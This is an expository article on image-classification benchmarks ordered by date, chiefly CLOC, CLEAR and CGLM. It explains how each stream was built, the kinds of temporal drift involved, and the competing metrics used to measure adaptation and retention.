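# Benchmarks built from dated image streams, such as CLOC and CLEAR, and whether they measure adaptation to future data

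## What these benchmarks are meant to measure

Continual learning is the training of a model on data that arrive over time and whose distribution changes. In most image classification, someone shuffles a dataset, sets part of it aside for testing and trains a model on the rest. The dates of the photographs play no part, so the test images differ from the training images only by chance. In real use, however, a classifier can train only on past images and has to label later ones.

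A few benchmarks reproduce that situation with a dated stream, which is a dataset ordered by when people took or uploaded each image. The best known are CLOC and CLEAR. *Online Continual Learning with Natural Distribution Shifts* (Cai, Sener and Koltun, 2021) introduces CLOC, which is built from 39 million photographs whose location the model has to guess. *The CLEAR Benchmark* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2022) follows a fixed set of image classes from 2004 to 2014. Both benchmarks score a model on images later than the ones it has trained on. This score is meant to reflect adaptation, which is improvement on new data that comes from updating the model on recent data. For most of its history, the field instead measured retention, which is accuracy on data from earlier in the stream.

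### Forgetting and replay

Researchers are interested in retention because a neural network can lose what it learned from old data when it is trained on new data. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce its error on the current data, which can move them away from the values that suited the old data. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed that the damage would be mild, because many small adjustments would mostly cancel out. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, found that it was drastic, even after a little training on new material. McCloskey and Cohen called the effect "catastrophic", and it is now known as catastrophic forgetting. In *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) point out that the same network can learn both sets of data if the examples are interleaved, so limited capacity does not explain the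 forgetting.

That observation suggests the most popular remedy, replay, which keeps some past examples in a buffer and mixes them into later training so that the model reduces its error on new and old images at once. Bidaki, Mohammadkhah and colleagues (2025), in *Online Continual Learning*, found replay in 62 of the 81 methods they reviewed. If the buffer holds everything, replay becomes joint training, which means training on all the data seen so far. Joint training needs more storage and computation as the stream grows, so researchers often treat it as an upper limit on the performance of methods that need less of both. According to van de Ven and colleagues, companies tend to take the even cruder approach of periodically retraining the whole network from scratch on all their data.

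Protecting old knowledge also limits new learning, because a network that barely changes learns little. This trade-off is known as the stability-plasticity dilemma. Average accuracy over old and new data can hide the trade-off completely, because a model that scores 0% on the first task and 100% on the second has the same average as one with the scores reversed.

### Task-, domain- and class-incremental settings

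*Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) describes and compares three standard settings, which differ in what the model has to infer. Split MNIST shows the differences clearly. It divides MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, into five pairs of digits and presents them one pair at a time.

In the task-incremental setting, the model is told which pair of digits each test image comes from, so it only has to decide between, say, 0 and 1. In the domain-incremental setting, the model always decides whether a digit is odd or even, but the digits change and it isn't told which pair an image comes from. In the class-incremental setting, the model must name the digit out of all those it has met, including digits it never saw together in training. Forgetting is most severe in this last setting. Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Practical Guide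 to Streaming Continual Learning* that if training continues on each new pair with no safeguard, accuracy on the earlier digits falls almost to zero because the model predicts only the latest pair.

Split-CIFAR-10 does the same with CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, usually split into five groups of two. It is a class-incremental benchmark when the model is tested on all the classes it has seen so far. Permuted-MNIST keeps all ten digits and their labels but rearranges the pixels of every image in a new way for each task. It is normally used as a domain-incremental benchmark because the labels stay fixed while the images change, though real images would not change in this way. Lin and colleagues object to the abrupt jumps between tasks in both benchmarks.

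CLEAR is a domain-incremental benchmark, with the same eleven labels in every period. CLOC also uses a fixed set of labels, 712 regions of the earth, but has no marked boundaries between tasks.

### Three kinds of temporal shift

Temporal shift can be a change in the images (x), in how often each label (y) occurs, or in what a label means.

When the typical appearance of a class changes, so does P(x|y), the distribution of images given the label. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with laptops from CLEAR, comparing a 2004 Apple PowerBook G4 with a 2011 MacBook Pro. A person in either year would have called both machines computers, but a classifier whose training stopped in 2004 was never trained on anything shaped like the later one.

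*Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift* (2021) defines label shift as a change in label frequencies, P(y), while the appearance of each class, P(x|y), stays the same. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, assembled the records of 546 wildlife cameras at fixed sites, where the mix of species varies with season and migration. Vegetation and weather also change the background of the images over the same months, so this is not a pure case of label shift.

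The third kind concerns P(y|x), the label a given image should receive. Over CLEAR's decade, the everyday meaning of "camera" widened from standalone devices to include those in smartphones. A picture of a phone might therefore count as "camera" late in the stream but not early on.

Researchers who work on data streams make a related distinction between *virtual drift* and *real drift*. Cossu and colleagues define virtual drift as a change that brings new kinds of input but leaves the correct labels of all earlier examples the same, and real drift as one that changes the correct labels of earlier inputs. They suggest that CLEAR can easily supply real drift because its concepts change shape over time, but a change of shape isn't enough by their own definition. The PowerBook is still a computer in 2011, so the laptops show virtual drift, and only something like the phone that becomes a camera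 would count as real drift. The distinction matters in practice because old examples remain correct training data after virtual drift but can become wrong after real drift.

### "Online" and "offline"

Online continual learning usually means that the model trains on each example only once. In offline training, the model can go over the current batch of data any number of times.

Cai and colleagues define online learning differently, by the order of testing and training and by a deadline. The model predicts labels for a small batch of images, receives the true labels, and then trains on the batch within a fixed budget of computation and memory before the next batch arrives. It may also train on stored images again through replay.

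Lin and colleagues train on one period and test on the next. They call this procedure "streaming" rather than "online" because earlier papers had used "online" for a single pass through the data. Within a period their training is offline, meaning the model can revisit every image. They also doubt that using a single pass is a good guide to speed. GEM, a well-known method, uses each example once but solves a computationally demanding optimisation problem at every update.

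"Streaming" can also mean training on one example at a time, which van de Ven and colleagues give as its usual sense. Bidaki and colleagues found no agreed definition of online continual learning in the literature. They list three usual conditions, which are small batches in real time, a single pass through the data, and tasks whose labels do not overlap, but note that some studies drop the last. If applied strictly, that condition would exclude CLOC, which uses the same labels throughout. Two results described as "online" may therefore come from quite different experiments.

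### Why adaptation and retention became separate aims

Cossu and colleagues trace the split between adaptation and retention to the different problems that two research communities studying changing data began with. Streaming machine learning started with sources such as sensors, which produce data without end. A model there must give predictions at any moment, process each example only once and use little memory. When the world changes, old data may be misleading, so the model is judged by how quickly it becomes reliable again. In *prequential*, or test-then-train, evaluation, the model predicts each new example, is scored on that prediction, and then learns from the example. A model can forget old data without lowering its score unless the old conditions return.

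Continual learning, by contrast, grew out of research on catastrophic forgetting in neural networks. Its typical stream was a static dataset cut into pieces, so nothing a model learned early became false later. Forgetting was always a loss, and it made sense to test the model on held-out images from every earlier piece. Researchers could also train on each piece for as long as they wished. Cai and colleagues criticise this setup because a model with unlimited time can learn every task from scratch and still do well, so the test doesn't measure fast learning.

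To test whether pursuing one aim damages the other, Cossu and colleagues ran both kinds of evaluation on MNIST with a small neural network. For virtual drift, the network sorted digits into odd and even while a new pair of digits arrived at each stage. For real drift, all the digits were present throughout, but the task changed from identifying odd digits to identifying those greater than four, then multiples of three, and so on. They scored agreement with the true labels on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

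Under virtual drift, replay averaged 0.94 over the current and earlier stages, against 0.46 for the same network without it, but performed slightly worse on the incoming data. Under real drift, the averages were 0.27 with replay and 0.24 without, and replay had serious trouble learning the new question because its buffer was full of answers to the old ones. The low averages are partly due to the design, since no model can give one digit two contradictory labels without knowing which question applies. The trouble with the current question is more informative because it shows stored examples interfering with adaptation.

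On real photographs, the conflict can be much weaker. In *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026), Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues compared joint training with a model that restarts at every period and trains only on that period. They gave both the same number of updates and measured accuracy on the current period throughout training. On CLEAR, joint training averaged 0.681 and the restarting model 0.465. On a sequence of five unrelated image datasets, the restarting model did better, averaging 0.470 against 0.430 for joint training.

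Much of the gap between the joint model and the restarted network on CLEAR comes from the time the restarted network needs to learn anything at all, so the gap overstates the value of old photographs. With four times as many updates per period, it shrank from 0.216 to about 0.1, and by the end of each period the two models were practically level. Old images gave the joint model a head start and did no visible harm. Lanzillota and colleagues conclude that retention helps adaptation only to the extent that the past still predicts the future, so its benefit depends on the stream as well as the method.

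### Three meanings of success on future data

Even setting aside retention, "doing well on future data" is ambiguous. It can mean that a frozen model stays accurate, that a model stays accurate as it is updated, or that a model recovers quickly after the data changes.

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of five dated datasets, has two evaluation procedures. Eval-Fix trains a model on data up to a cut-off date and tests it, without further updates, on everything later. On Yearbook, a set of American high-school portraits from 1930 to 2013, the model trains on photographs from before 1970 and then classifies later ones, taken after fashions and styles had changed. A high score means that what the model learned still works on later data, but it cannot be evidence of adaptation because the model is not updated after the cut-off. Eval-Stream updates the model at each time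 step and tests it on the next few, which is closer to what CLOC and CLEAR do.

However, a model that keeps up has not necessarily gained anything from its updates. A frozen model might have scored just as well if the world has hardly changed, and updates can also lower accuracy. Jeon and colleagues tested BioCLIP 2, a large model already trained on biological images, on successive intervals at 20 camera sites. The frozen model averaged 75.8% accuracy. After ordinary training on all the labelled images from the site up to that point, the model averaged 53.2% on the next interval. Training that altered fewer parameters and compensated for rare species raised the average to 82.2%. The frozen model's score is needed to tell that the first kind of update reduced accuracy and the second improved it.

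Recovery is harder to pin down. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, observe that two models can show the same average gap between present and future accuracy although one never recovers from a change and the other adapts rapidly. A fall in accuracy may also mean that the later images are harder for any model. To separate the two, they divide the accuracy at time τ of a model trained at time t by the accuracy of a model trained at τ itself:

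g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ)

A value near 1 means that the older model is about as accurate as a fresh one, however hard that period's data is. The paper uses this ratio to calculate how many time steps a model lasts before it drops below a chosen fraction of the fresh model's accuracy. On satellite images of land use, a model updated yearly stayed above a lenient threshold of 60% for an average of 5.1 years after its updates stopped, in a test that looked no more than six years ahead. Despite the paper's title, this measures how long a frozen model stays usable. It usefully corrects for harder data, but it doesn't measure how long a model takes to recover.

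Measuring how quickly a model recovers from a change requires knowing when the change happened. Cossu and colleagues knew this in their MNIST experiments because they chose when to switch the digits or the question, and they restarted their running score at each switch. Dated streams of photographs rarely have such clear starting points. For example, "camera" did not begin to include phones on a particular day. Researchers then have to use average accuracy over the whole stream, which is a poor measure of recovery speed. A model that stays at 70% accuracy throughout gets the same average as one that drops to 50% after a change and climbs steadily to 90%.

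## Building a stream from dated images

The drift in a dated stream comes partly from changes in the world and partly from choices made in building the stream. Its builders decide which date to sort by, where the labels come from and which photographs to leave out, and any of these choices can add drift, hide it or change its kind. CLOC and CLEAR are good examples because both draw on YFCC100M, a collection of about 100 million photographs and videos that users of the photo-sharing site Flickr published under Creative Commons licences. A third benchmark, Continual Google Landmarks (CGLM), uses photographs from Wikimedia Commons, the media library that supplies Wikipedia.

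| Benchmark | Photographs | Classes | Sorted by | Source of labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLOC | 39 million | 712 regions | date taken | geotags |
| CLEAR-10 | 33,000 labelled, out of 7.8 million | 10 concepts and a background class | date uploaded | retrieval by a model, then human checks |
| CLEAR-100 | a labelled part of 40 million | 100 concepts | date uploaded | retrieval by a model, then human checks |
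| CGLM | about 580,000 | 10,788 landmarks | date uploaded | an existing landmark dataset |

### Location labels in CLOC

Cai and colleagues started with photographs that had both a date and a geotag, the latitude and longitude that the camera recorded or the user entered. They discarded photographs dated before 2004, because such dates are typically camera defaults that the owner never changed. They then sorted the rest by capture time.

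Cai and colleagues used the earliest 5%, about 2 million photographs, to tune settings such as the learning rate. They drew another 1%, or 392,000 images, at random from the whole period to test models on past and future data. The other 39 million make up the stream.

Tuning on the earliest photographs stops researchers from picking settings that happen to suit later years, but it also removes the first years from the stream. The date filter runs from 2004 to 2014, whereas *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (2023) gives the stream's range as 2007 to 2014, probably because the first 5% of photographs, used for tuning, covers the period when Flickr was small. If someone took ten pictures of the same square, one can land in the random 1% that is held out while nine stay in the stream, and the model may then be marked correct for recognising a near-copy of a training image. Splitting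 the data by user would have avoided this problem.

Location is an attractive label for 39 million images, which would have been too expensive to label by hand. Each photograph comes with a geotag, and a program can look up the region that contains those coordinates.

Cai and colleagues turned coordinates into classes using S2, a system that divides the earth's surface into nested cells. They split regions with more photographs more finely, so that each class contained between 50 and 10,000 photographs from the tuning set. This produced 712 cells. A later paper, *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* (Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), gives the count as 713 in one place and 718 in another. The figure of 713 probably includes the extra output that the benchmark's code repository, *CLOC* (Cai, Sener and Koltun), adds for places outside every cell.

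The cell boundaries never change, and they reflect where Flickr users took photographs in the tuning years. A region that few of them had visited by then remains one large cell throughout the stream, however popular it becomes. In the tuning set, no class can be more than 200 times as common as another, but the frequencies can move outside that range afterwards. CLOC therefore leaves label shift in the stream, and a region where photography grows quickly appears as a single class that becomes more common.

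Even the correct cell gives only a rough location. Only about 5% of the photographs lie within 1 km of the centre of their cell, roughly 30% within 25 km and roughly 80% within 200 km. Most photographs also lack the clues needed to locate them exactly. A birthday cake or a hotel room could be almost anywhere. Cai and colleagues trained a network for one pass over shuffled CLOC data, which removes the difficulty of drift, and it still chose the right cell for only about 17% of held-out images, compared with about 0.14% by chance. More training would raise this accuracy, but it plainly could not reach 100%.

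This ambiguity affects the kind of drift that a CLOC score can register. By Bayes' rule, the probability of region y given image x is

P(y|x) ∝ P(x|y) · P(y)

A model can locate a photograph of the Eiffel Tower from the image alone. An anonymous beach may fit many regions about equally well, so the best guess is the one that currently supplies the most photographs. If a different region starts to supply the most, a model can gain accuracy by updating its estimate of how common each region is, without learning anything new about how places look. A rise in CLOC accuracy after an update may therefore reflect label shift more than visual change.

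The stream also preserves short-term order. Cai and colleagues group consecutive images from the same user into an "album", since such images usually come from the same region. The average album holds 1.157 images, so most are single photographs, although neighbouring albums can still share a label. If the 39 million photographs were spread evenly over eight years, there would be about 13,000 a day, and a training batch of 256 would cover roughly half an hour. At that scale, seasons, holidays and single events can all affect which images appear. The real rate varied from year to year, so a model that needs a fixed number of images to adapt would take longer in a quiet year than in a busy one.

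### Retrieved classes in CLEAR

Lin and colleagues wanted their classes to be recognisable visual concepts, so they had to find the labels themselves. Because the full YFCC100M collection takes up more than 10 terabytes, they downloaded its metadata and a random 7.8 million images. They sorted these by upload date and split them into 11 buckets of about 0.7 million each. The first bucket, number 0, supplies unlabelled images for pretraining, and the other ten have labels.

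CLEAR's buckets each hold the same number of images. They span a year on average, but a bucket from a period of heavy uploading covers less time than one from a quiet period. One pair of neighbouring buckets may therefore show more drift than another only because its buckets are further apart in time. Grouping up to a year or so of photographs also hides most seasonal change, which CLOC keeps. CLEAR is suited to slow changes, such as a new generation of laptops.

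Lin and colleagues then chose ten concepts, including computers and cameras, and added a background class. The CLEAR Benchmark documentation describes a search for "dynamic visual concepts" that are common on the internet, and gives the shift from bulky desktop computers to laptops as an example. Choosing concepts that change makes sense for a benchmark that needs drift, but it means that the amount of drift in CLEAR can't be used to estimate how quickly visual classes change in general, since classes such as spoons and staircases would presumably show less.

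To find examples, they used CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021 and trained to match images with text. CLIP converts both an image x and a text query q into vectors, f(x) and g(q), and the cosine similarity between the two measures how well they match:

s(x, q) = f(x) · g(q) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖g(q)‖)

Lin and colleagues adjusted the wording of the queries until CLIP retrieved the concepts well. For each concept, they ranked all the images in a bucket and kept the top 0.1%, about 700 candidates. Around 20% of these were wrong. At least three crowd workers checked each candidate, and they also removed inappropriate pictures. According to CLEAR Benchmark's *Visio-Linguistic Dataset Curation*, these checks were meant to bring precision to 99%. The final dataset has 300 images per class in each labelled bucket, or 3,300 per bucket and 33,000 in all.

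Lin and colleagues removed label shift from the labelled data by fixing the number of images per class in each bucket at 300. Computers make up the same share of every bucket, whatever their share of Flickr uploads was. A model can't raise its accuracy by favouring classes that have recently become common, as it can on CLOC, so a drop in accuracy on later buckets is easier to attribute to a change in the images. However, a high score on CLEAR does not show that a model can handle changing class frequencies.

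The annotation probably also removed most changes in the meaning of class names. If workers in the 2020s applied a single definition of "camera" to photographs from every year, the label stayed fixed even as everyday usage changed. The remaining change is mainly in how each class looks.

Three hundred images is also a small sample for measuring slow change. If a model labels 90% of images correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 1 percentage point for a bucket of 3,300 independent test images and about 3.4 points for a single class of 300. A two-point change in accuracy on "camera" between neighbouring buckets would therefore be weak evidence of drift, and multiple training runs would not fix this, because the test images stay the same.

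The use of CLIP raises a more serious concern. Workers could only approve images that CLIP had already ranked in the top 0.1%, so a photograph of an odd-looking computer, or of an ordinary one half hidden under papers, might never have reached them. CLIP also learned what a typical computer looks like from training that ended years after the last photograph in the stream. If it ranks typical-looking computers higher, it will select similar images from each bucket, and the decade will look more uniform than it was. This effect is inferred, not measured, and may be limited. CLIP ranked each bucket separately, so old-fashioned machines did not have to compete with newer ones, and the queries may also have matched a broad range of designs.

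One could test this concern by having people label a random sample from each bucket, with no retrieval step. If accuracy fell more steeply over time on that sample than on CLEAR, retrieval would be the likely reason. Selecting images with CLIP also favors models built on it, because the included images are ones that CLIP easily matches with their class. This would inflate those models' accuracy in every period and could leave little room for updates to improve it.

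CLEAR-100, released in July 2022, applies the same approach to 40 million photographs, with 100 classes and about 3.6 million unlabelled images per bucket. Its classes include watches, which changed from analogue to digital, and video games, which moved from flat pixel art to realistic 3D graphics. Lin and colleagues released new test sets for both versions at the same time. Having more classes makes the benchmark less dependent on ten hand-picked concepts, but the retrieval problem remains because the images for these classes are also selected with CLIP.

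### Landmarks with few examples each

In *Online Continual Learning Without the Storage Constraint*, Prabhu, Cai and colleagues (2023) built CGLM from Google Landmarks v2, a dataset of photographs labelled by landmark. They took its cleaned training portion, dropped images without an upload date and removed landmarks with fewer than 25 images, which left 10,788 classes. They then sorted the remaining images by date.

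The paper gives CGLM's size as 580,000 images in its abstract and one part of its appendix, but as 430,000 in another part. The lower figure probably leaves out the images used for testing and tuning. The paper sets aside 10% of the images for testing and the first 20% of the rest for tuning, which would leave about 418,000, close to 430,000 but not equal to it. Later papers have copied both figures. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* uses 430,000, while *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* (2023) uses 20 steps of 29,000 images, or 580,000 in total. Anyone comparing results on CGLM should check whether the stream included the tuning images.

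CGLM is long-tailed, meaning that a few landmarks have many photographs and most have few. Its 580,000 images average 54 per landmark over the entire stream, compared with about 55,000 per region in CLOC. A model on CGLM must learn from a handful of examples and may not see a landmark again for a long time, so forgetting hurts its accuracy even on new images. Prabhu and colleagues kept only landmarks with at least 25 images over the whole period, which shortens the tail somewhat. This rule also depends on hindsight, and it may have excluded landmarks that people started to photograph only near the end, because these had less time to reach 25.

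The drift in CGLM probably differs from the drift in CLEAR. Photos of a cathedral taken ten years apart look much the same, apart from scaffolding, weather and camera quality, while the mix of landmarks that people upload can change within days. This suggests that label shift accounts for much of the drift, though we can't establish that from the way the dataset was built alone.

A dated stream can also come from sources other than photo-sharing sites. Wanderlust, a 2021 benchmark, uses video that one graduate student recorded with a wearable camera over nine months, and models must detect 105 kinds of object in it. Because the frames closely follow one person's life, the drift reflects that person's routines and movements as well as any change in the objects.

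### Capture dates and upload dates

CLOC and CLEAR take their photographs from the same site but order them by different dates. If a user photographed a laptop in 2008 and uploaded the picture in 2012, ordering by capture date places it with other pictures taken in 2008, while ordering by upload date places it in 2012, among pictures of newer laptops.

Sorting images by upload date matches the order in which a classifier running on Flickr would have received them. Sorting by capture date is better for studying changes in the world, but it lets a model train on some photographs years before anyone had shared them. With upload dates, old photographs that were uploaded late end up in recent buckets. This weakens the visible drift in CLEAR, although a real service would receive the same mixture of old and new scenes.

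The choice between upload order and capture order also affects how many similar images arrive together. A user back from a trip may upload a hundred pictures in a few minutes. In upload order, these can sit next to one another, while capture order spreads them over the days of the trip, with other people's photographs in between. Hammoud and colleagues found that neighbouring labels agree much more often in CGLM than in CLOC. The ordering may be one reason, but the two datasets differ in too many other ways to be sure.

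The main weakness of ordering photographs by capture time is that camera clocks can be wrong. Removing photographs dated before 2004 excludes many whose cameras had reset to a default date, but a model first sold in 2009 might reset to January 2009 when its battery runs out, and its photographs from 2012 would then pass the filter with a false date. Cai and colleagues describe no check for this. Many cameras also record local time without a time zone, so photographs taken at noon in Paris and noon in New York appear simultaneous although they were taken six hours apart. Errors of hours hardly matter for drift over years, but errors of years mix old and new photographs, which makes the periods look more alike.

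CLEAR's records include both capture and upload dates, so a researcher can compare them to find some dating problems. If a photograph's capture date is later than its upload date, and time zones do not explain the difference, the camera's clock must have been wrong. A capture date long before the upload date suggests either a late upload or a clock set too early. Repeating the experiment with the same labelled images, sorted once by capture date and once by upload date, would show whether the choice of date changes the result.

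Published descriptions of CLOC disagree about which date orders its images. Cai and colleagues state that images taken earlier come first. Prabhu and colleagues say the images are in upload order, but they took their metadata from Cai and colleagues, so they may have misdescribed capture order. *Continual Learning on a Diet* (2024) reports splitting both CLOC and CGLM into 20 tasks by upload time. If the paper did re-sort CLOC, its stream differs from the original. The split also changes the timescale, since twenty tasks over eight years average almost five months each, while a batch of 256 images covers half an hour. Two papers can therefore both report accuracy on CLOC while testing very different problems on the same photographs.

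### Changes in who takes the photographs

Cai and colleagues found that CLOC is heavily biased towards North America and Europe, which they attribute to where Flickr's users live. The fine cells are concentrated where photographs were plentiful, so average accuracy mostly reflects performance on those two continents. A model could get much worse at recognising places in Africa with hardly any effect on the average.

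The number of photographs per year also changed over CLOC's period, and the people taking them surely changed too. New users joined, others left, and phones made it easier to take and share casual pictures. If many people in Brazil joined Flickr in one year, Brazilian labels would become more common in CLOC even if nothing in Brazil had changed. If professional photographers left Flickr, the typical picture of a dress in CLEAR might become blurrier even if dresses had not changed.

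A new group of users on a photo service can change the images in the stream. A model used by that service has to handle this change, but it is a confounder for someone who wants to know how fast the appearance of objects changes. CLEAR's equal class sizes remove the effect of new users on how often each concept occurs, but not on how people photograph the concept.

A partial remedy is to follow a fixed group of users who contributed throughout the period. If accuracy on later images falls as much within that group as in the full stream, newcomers are unlikely to be the main cause. The group would be smaller than the full set of users, and its members would probably be more committed to photography than average. Their cameras and interests would also still change, so the comparison could narrow down the possible causes but not settle which is responsible.

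### Obtaining the data

All of these datasets can be downloaded publicly, but a published link does not guarantee a complete copy. Cai and colleagues originally provided CLOC's metadata and a script that downloads the images and can resume after an interruption. Their repository now directs users to the newer *Continual Learning Datasets* for a faster and easier download. There, Hammoud and colleagues offer CLOC and CGLM through a script and a cloud storage bucket, along with files that give the order of the images. CLEAR-10 and CLEAR-100 can be downloaded from the project's site, and CLEAR Benchmark's *Avalanche Integration* describes how to access them through Avalanche, a software library for continual learning.

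The number of readable images is worth comparing with the published total before a run, by year and class as well as overall, because missing files are most harmful when they are unevenly spread. For example, if users had deleted more of their older photographs and a copy reflected those deletions, the early part of the stream would contain fewer images, and a fixed number of training steps would cover more time there. The order file is also worth checking, since it determines whether "later" means taken later or uploaded later. A report of results should state which copy and order file were used and how many images were missing.

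## Choosing which future data to test on

Sorting images by date fixes the order in which a model receives them, but researchers still have to decide how far ahead to test, whether the model keeps training in the meantime and how to average the results. These choices can change how methods rank, and they determine whether a score reflects how accurate a frozen model remains, how accurate a model stays when it is updated, or how quickly accuracy recovers after a change.

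### Online accuracy

CLOC's test-then-train loop uses each photograph first as a test image and then as a training image. If a(s) is the accuracy on the batch that arrives at step s, online accuracy after t steps is the running average

online accuracy(t) = [a(1) + a(2) + … + a(t)] / t

Each a(s) comes from a slightly newer version of the model, so the score measures how well the model labels new images as it is updated. The model labels these images before training on them, so the score is not a training accuracy.

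Cai and colleagues feed the model 256 images per step but score only the first album, which holds 1.157 images on average. If they scored the whole batch, the model would label the later images without having trained on the ones just before them. The stream's 39 million images therefore take about 152,000 steps and yield about 176,000 scored images. This is enough to estimate overall accuracy precisely, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 0.14 points at 10% accuracy. A single month has only about 1,800 scored images and a margin of about 1.4 points, so a small monthly dip is weak evidence of a real drop in accuracy.

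Other work on CLOC uses the same name for a slightly different score. In *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning*, Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues (2023) feed in 128 images at a time and score all of them. At CLOC's average rate, Cai and colleagues test a few seconds ahead, while Ghunaim and colleagues test up to about 14 minutes ahead. Photographs taken this close together often share a label, which a model can exploit, so later work added near-future accuracy, which tests the model a fixed number of images further ahead.

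### Forward and backward transfer in CLOC

Online accuracy can't show how long a model would last without updates, or how much it has forgotten. For this, Cai and colleagues use the 392,000 images that they held out from the whole period. They save a copy of the model at step T and test it, without further training, on held-out images from other steps. If a_T(s) is the saved copy's accuracy on held-out images from step s, then

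forward transfer at T, over k steps = [a_T(T+1) + … + a_T(T+k)] / k

backward transfer at T, over k steps = [a_T(T) + a_T(T−1) + … + a_T(T−k+1)] / k

Forward transfer measures how well a frozen model keeps its accuracy on later images. Backward transfer measures retention, not success on future data. In a stream of H steps, Cai and colleagues measure backward transfer at H/3, 2H/3 and H, but forward transfer only at H/3 and 2H/3, because no images follow step H. They plot both as curves over k, and online accuracy as a curve over t, so readers can see whether one method does better early and another late. The forward curve from H/3 covers more than five years, and the one from 2H/3 covers about three.

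Which method is best can depend on the score used. Cai and colleagues compared schedules for the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's parameters. An adaptive schedule called PoLRS had the best online accuracy. A cosine schedule, which gradually reduces the learning rate to zero, had the worst online accuracy but the best backward transfer at the end of the stream and the best forward transfer at 2H/3. These results favour PoLRS for a model that will keep training and the cosine schedule for one that will soon be frozen.

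Each point on a transfer curve averages all the steps up to that distance, so images from next week and from three years ahead count equally. Ghunaim and colleagues warn that this can mislead when the near future matters more. They compared seven methods on a CLOC stream that kept delivering new images while slow methods were still training. Online accuracy ranged from 9.1% to 20.3%, and simple replay scored highest. But on the held-out images, no method's forward or backward transfer differed from simple replay's by more than 1.1 points.

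Replay's lead of up to 11 points in labelling the next few minutes of photographs mostly disappeared on photographs from the following years. The model may have adapted to conditions that soon passed, or it may have benefited from runs of photographs with the same label. Ghunaim and colleagues acknowledge that label correlations of this kind may have helped replay, and the transfer scores can't separate the two explanations.

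### The accuracy matrix

CLEAR has ten labelled periods, few enough to test every saved model on every period. The results fit in an accuracy matrix, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, introduced for sequences of separate tasks. Its entry R(i, j) is the accuracy on period j of the model trained up to period i. Here is an invented example with four periods, in per cent:

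| Model trained up to | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Period 1 | 90 | 87 | 85 | 82 |
| Period 2 | 90 | 91 | 88 | 86 |
| Period 3 | 91 | 91 | 92 | 89 |
| Period 4 | 91 | 92 | 92 | 93 |

Each row shows one frozen model's results across the periods, and each column shows successive models' results on the same images. The model trained only on period 1 scores 90% on that period and 82% on period 4. Lin and colleagues found a drop of the same size on CLEAR, but over ten periods.

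They summarise the matrix with five averages. The table shows four of them, where N is the number of periods:

| Score | Formula | In the example | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In-domain accuracy | sum of R(i, i) / N | (90 + 91 + 92 + 93) / 4 = 91.5 | accuracy on the current period |
| Next-domain accuracy | sum of R(i, i+1) / (N − 1) | (87 + 88 + 89) / 3 = 88.0 | how well an updated model keeps up |
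| Forward transfer | sum of R(i, j) for j > i, divided by N(N − 1)/2 | (87 + 85 + 82 + 88 + 86 + 89) / 6 = 86.2 | how well frozen models last |
| Backward transfer | sum of R(i, j) for j < i, divided by N(N − 1)/2 | (90 + 91 + 91 + 91 + 92 + 92) / 6 = 91.2 | retention |

In-domain accuracy is 3.5 points higher than next-domain accuracy, but this gap does not isolate the effect of testing on future data, because the two averages cover different models and test periods. In-domain accuracy includes the final model, which has no next period, and a test on period 1, for which there is no earlier model.

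Two comparisons are cleaner. Each of the first three models loses exactly 3 points between its own period and the next one, though this could be because the later images are harder for any model. On periods 2 to 4, the model that has already trained on the period averages 92.0%, 4 points more than the model from one period earlier. Image difficulty can't explain this gain because both models are tested on the same images, but the newer model has also had more training data.

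Other papers use some of these names for different metrics. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato calculate backward transfer by taking the final model's accuracy on each earlier task, subtracting the accuracy measured just after training on that task, and averaging the differences. In the example, the differences are 1, 1 and 0 points, so their backward transfer is 0.7. Díaz-Rodríguez, Filliat and colleagues (2018), in *Don't forget, there is more than forgetting*, average such differences after every task instead of only at the end, which gives 0.5. Lin and colleagues don't subtract the earlier accuracy, and get 91.2. A backward transfer of zero would mean no net forgetting under the two older definitions, but under CLEAR's it would mean that the model gets every old image wrong.

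Definitions of forward transfer differ too. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato test only on the next task and subtract the accuracy of an untrained network. With eleven equally common classes, that network would score about 9.1%, so the example's 88.0 would become 78.9. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues removed the subtraction and included all later tasks, and CLEAR uses their version. When Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues tested five methods on a class-incremental benchmark, all five had a forward transfer of exactly 0.1, presumably because no method could recognise classes it had not yet been trained on. The score is more useful on CLEAR, where the classes stay the same.

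Even "average accuracy" is ambiguous. Lin and colleagues describe it as another name for in-domain accuracy, which is 91.5 in the example. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato average the last row, which gives 92.0. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues average the diagonal and everything below it, which gives 91.3, and CLEAR's fifth score, "accuracy", uses the same formula. Readers can safely compare two reported scores only if both papers give the formula.

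### CLEAR's split and streaming protocols

Lin and colleagues fill in the matrix in two ways. Under the usual split protocol, they randomly assign 70% of each bucket to training and 30% to testing. Under the streaming protocol, they train on all 3,300 labelled images in one bucket and test on all 3,300 in the next. They then train on those test images and test on the bucket after that.

A 2021 comparison of the protocols included experience replay with a ResNet18, a fairly small image-recognition network, trained from scratch. Under the split protocol, this method's in-domain accuracy was 77.3% and its next-domain accuracy was 75.6%. The other eight methods tried with this network also did worse on the next bucket, by 1.7 to 2.8 points. This is good evidence that testing on images from the training period overstates accuracy on later ones.

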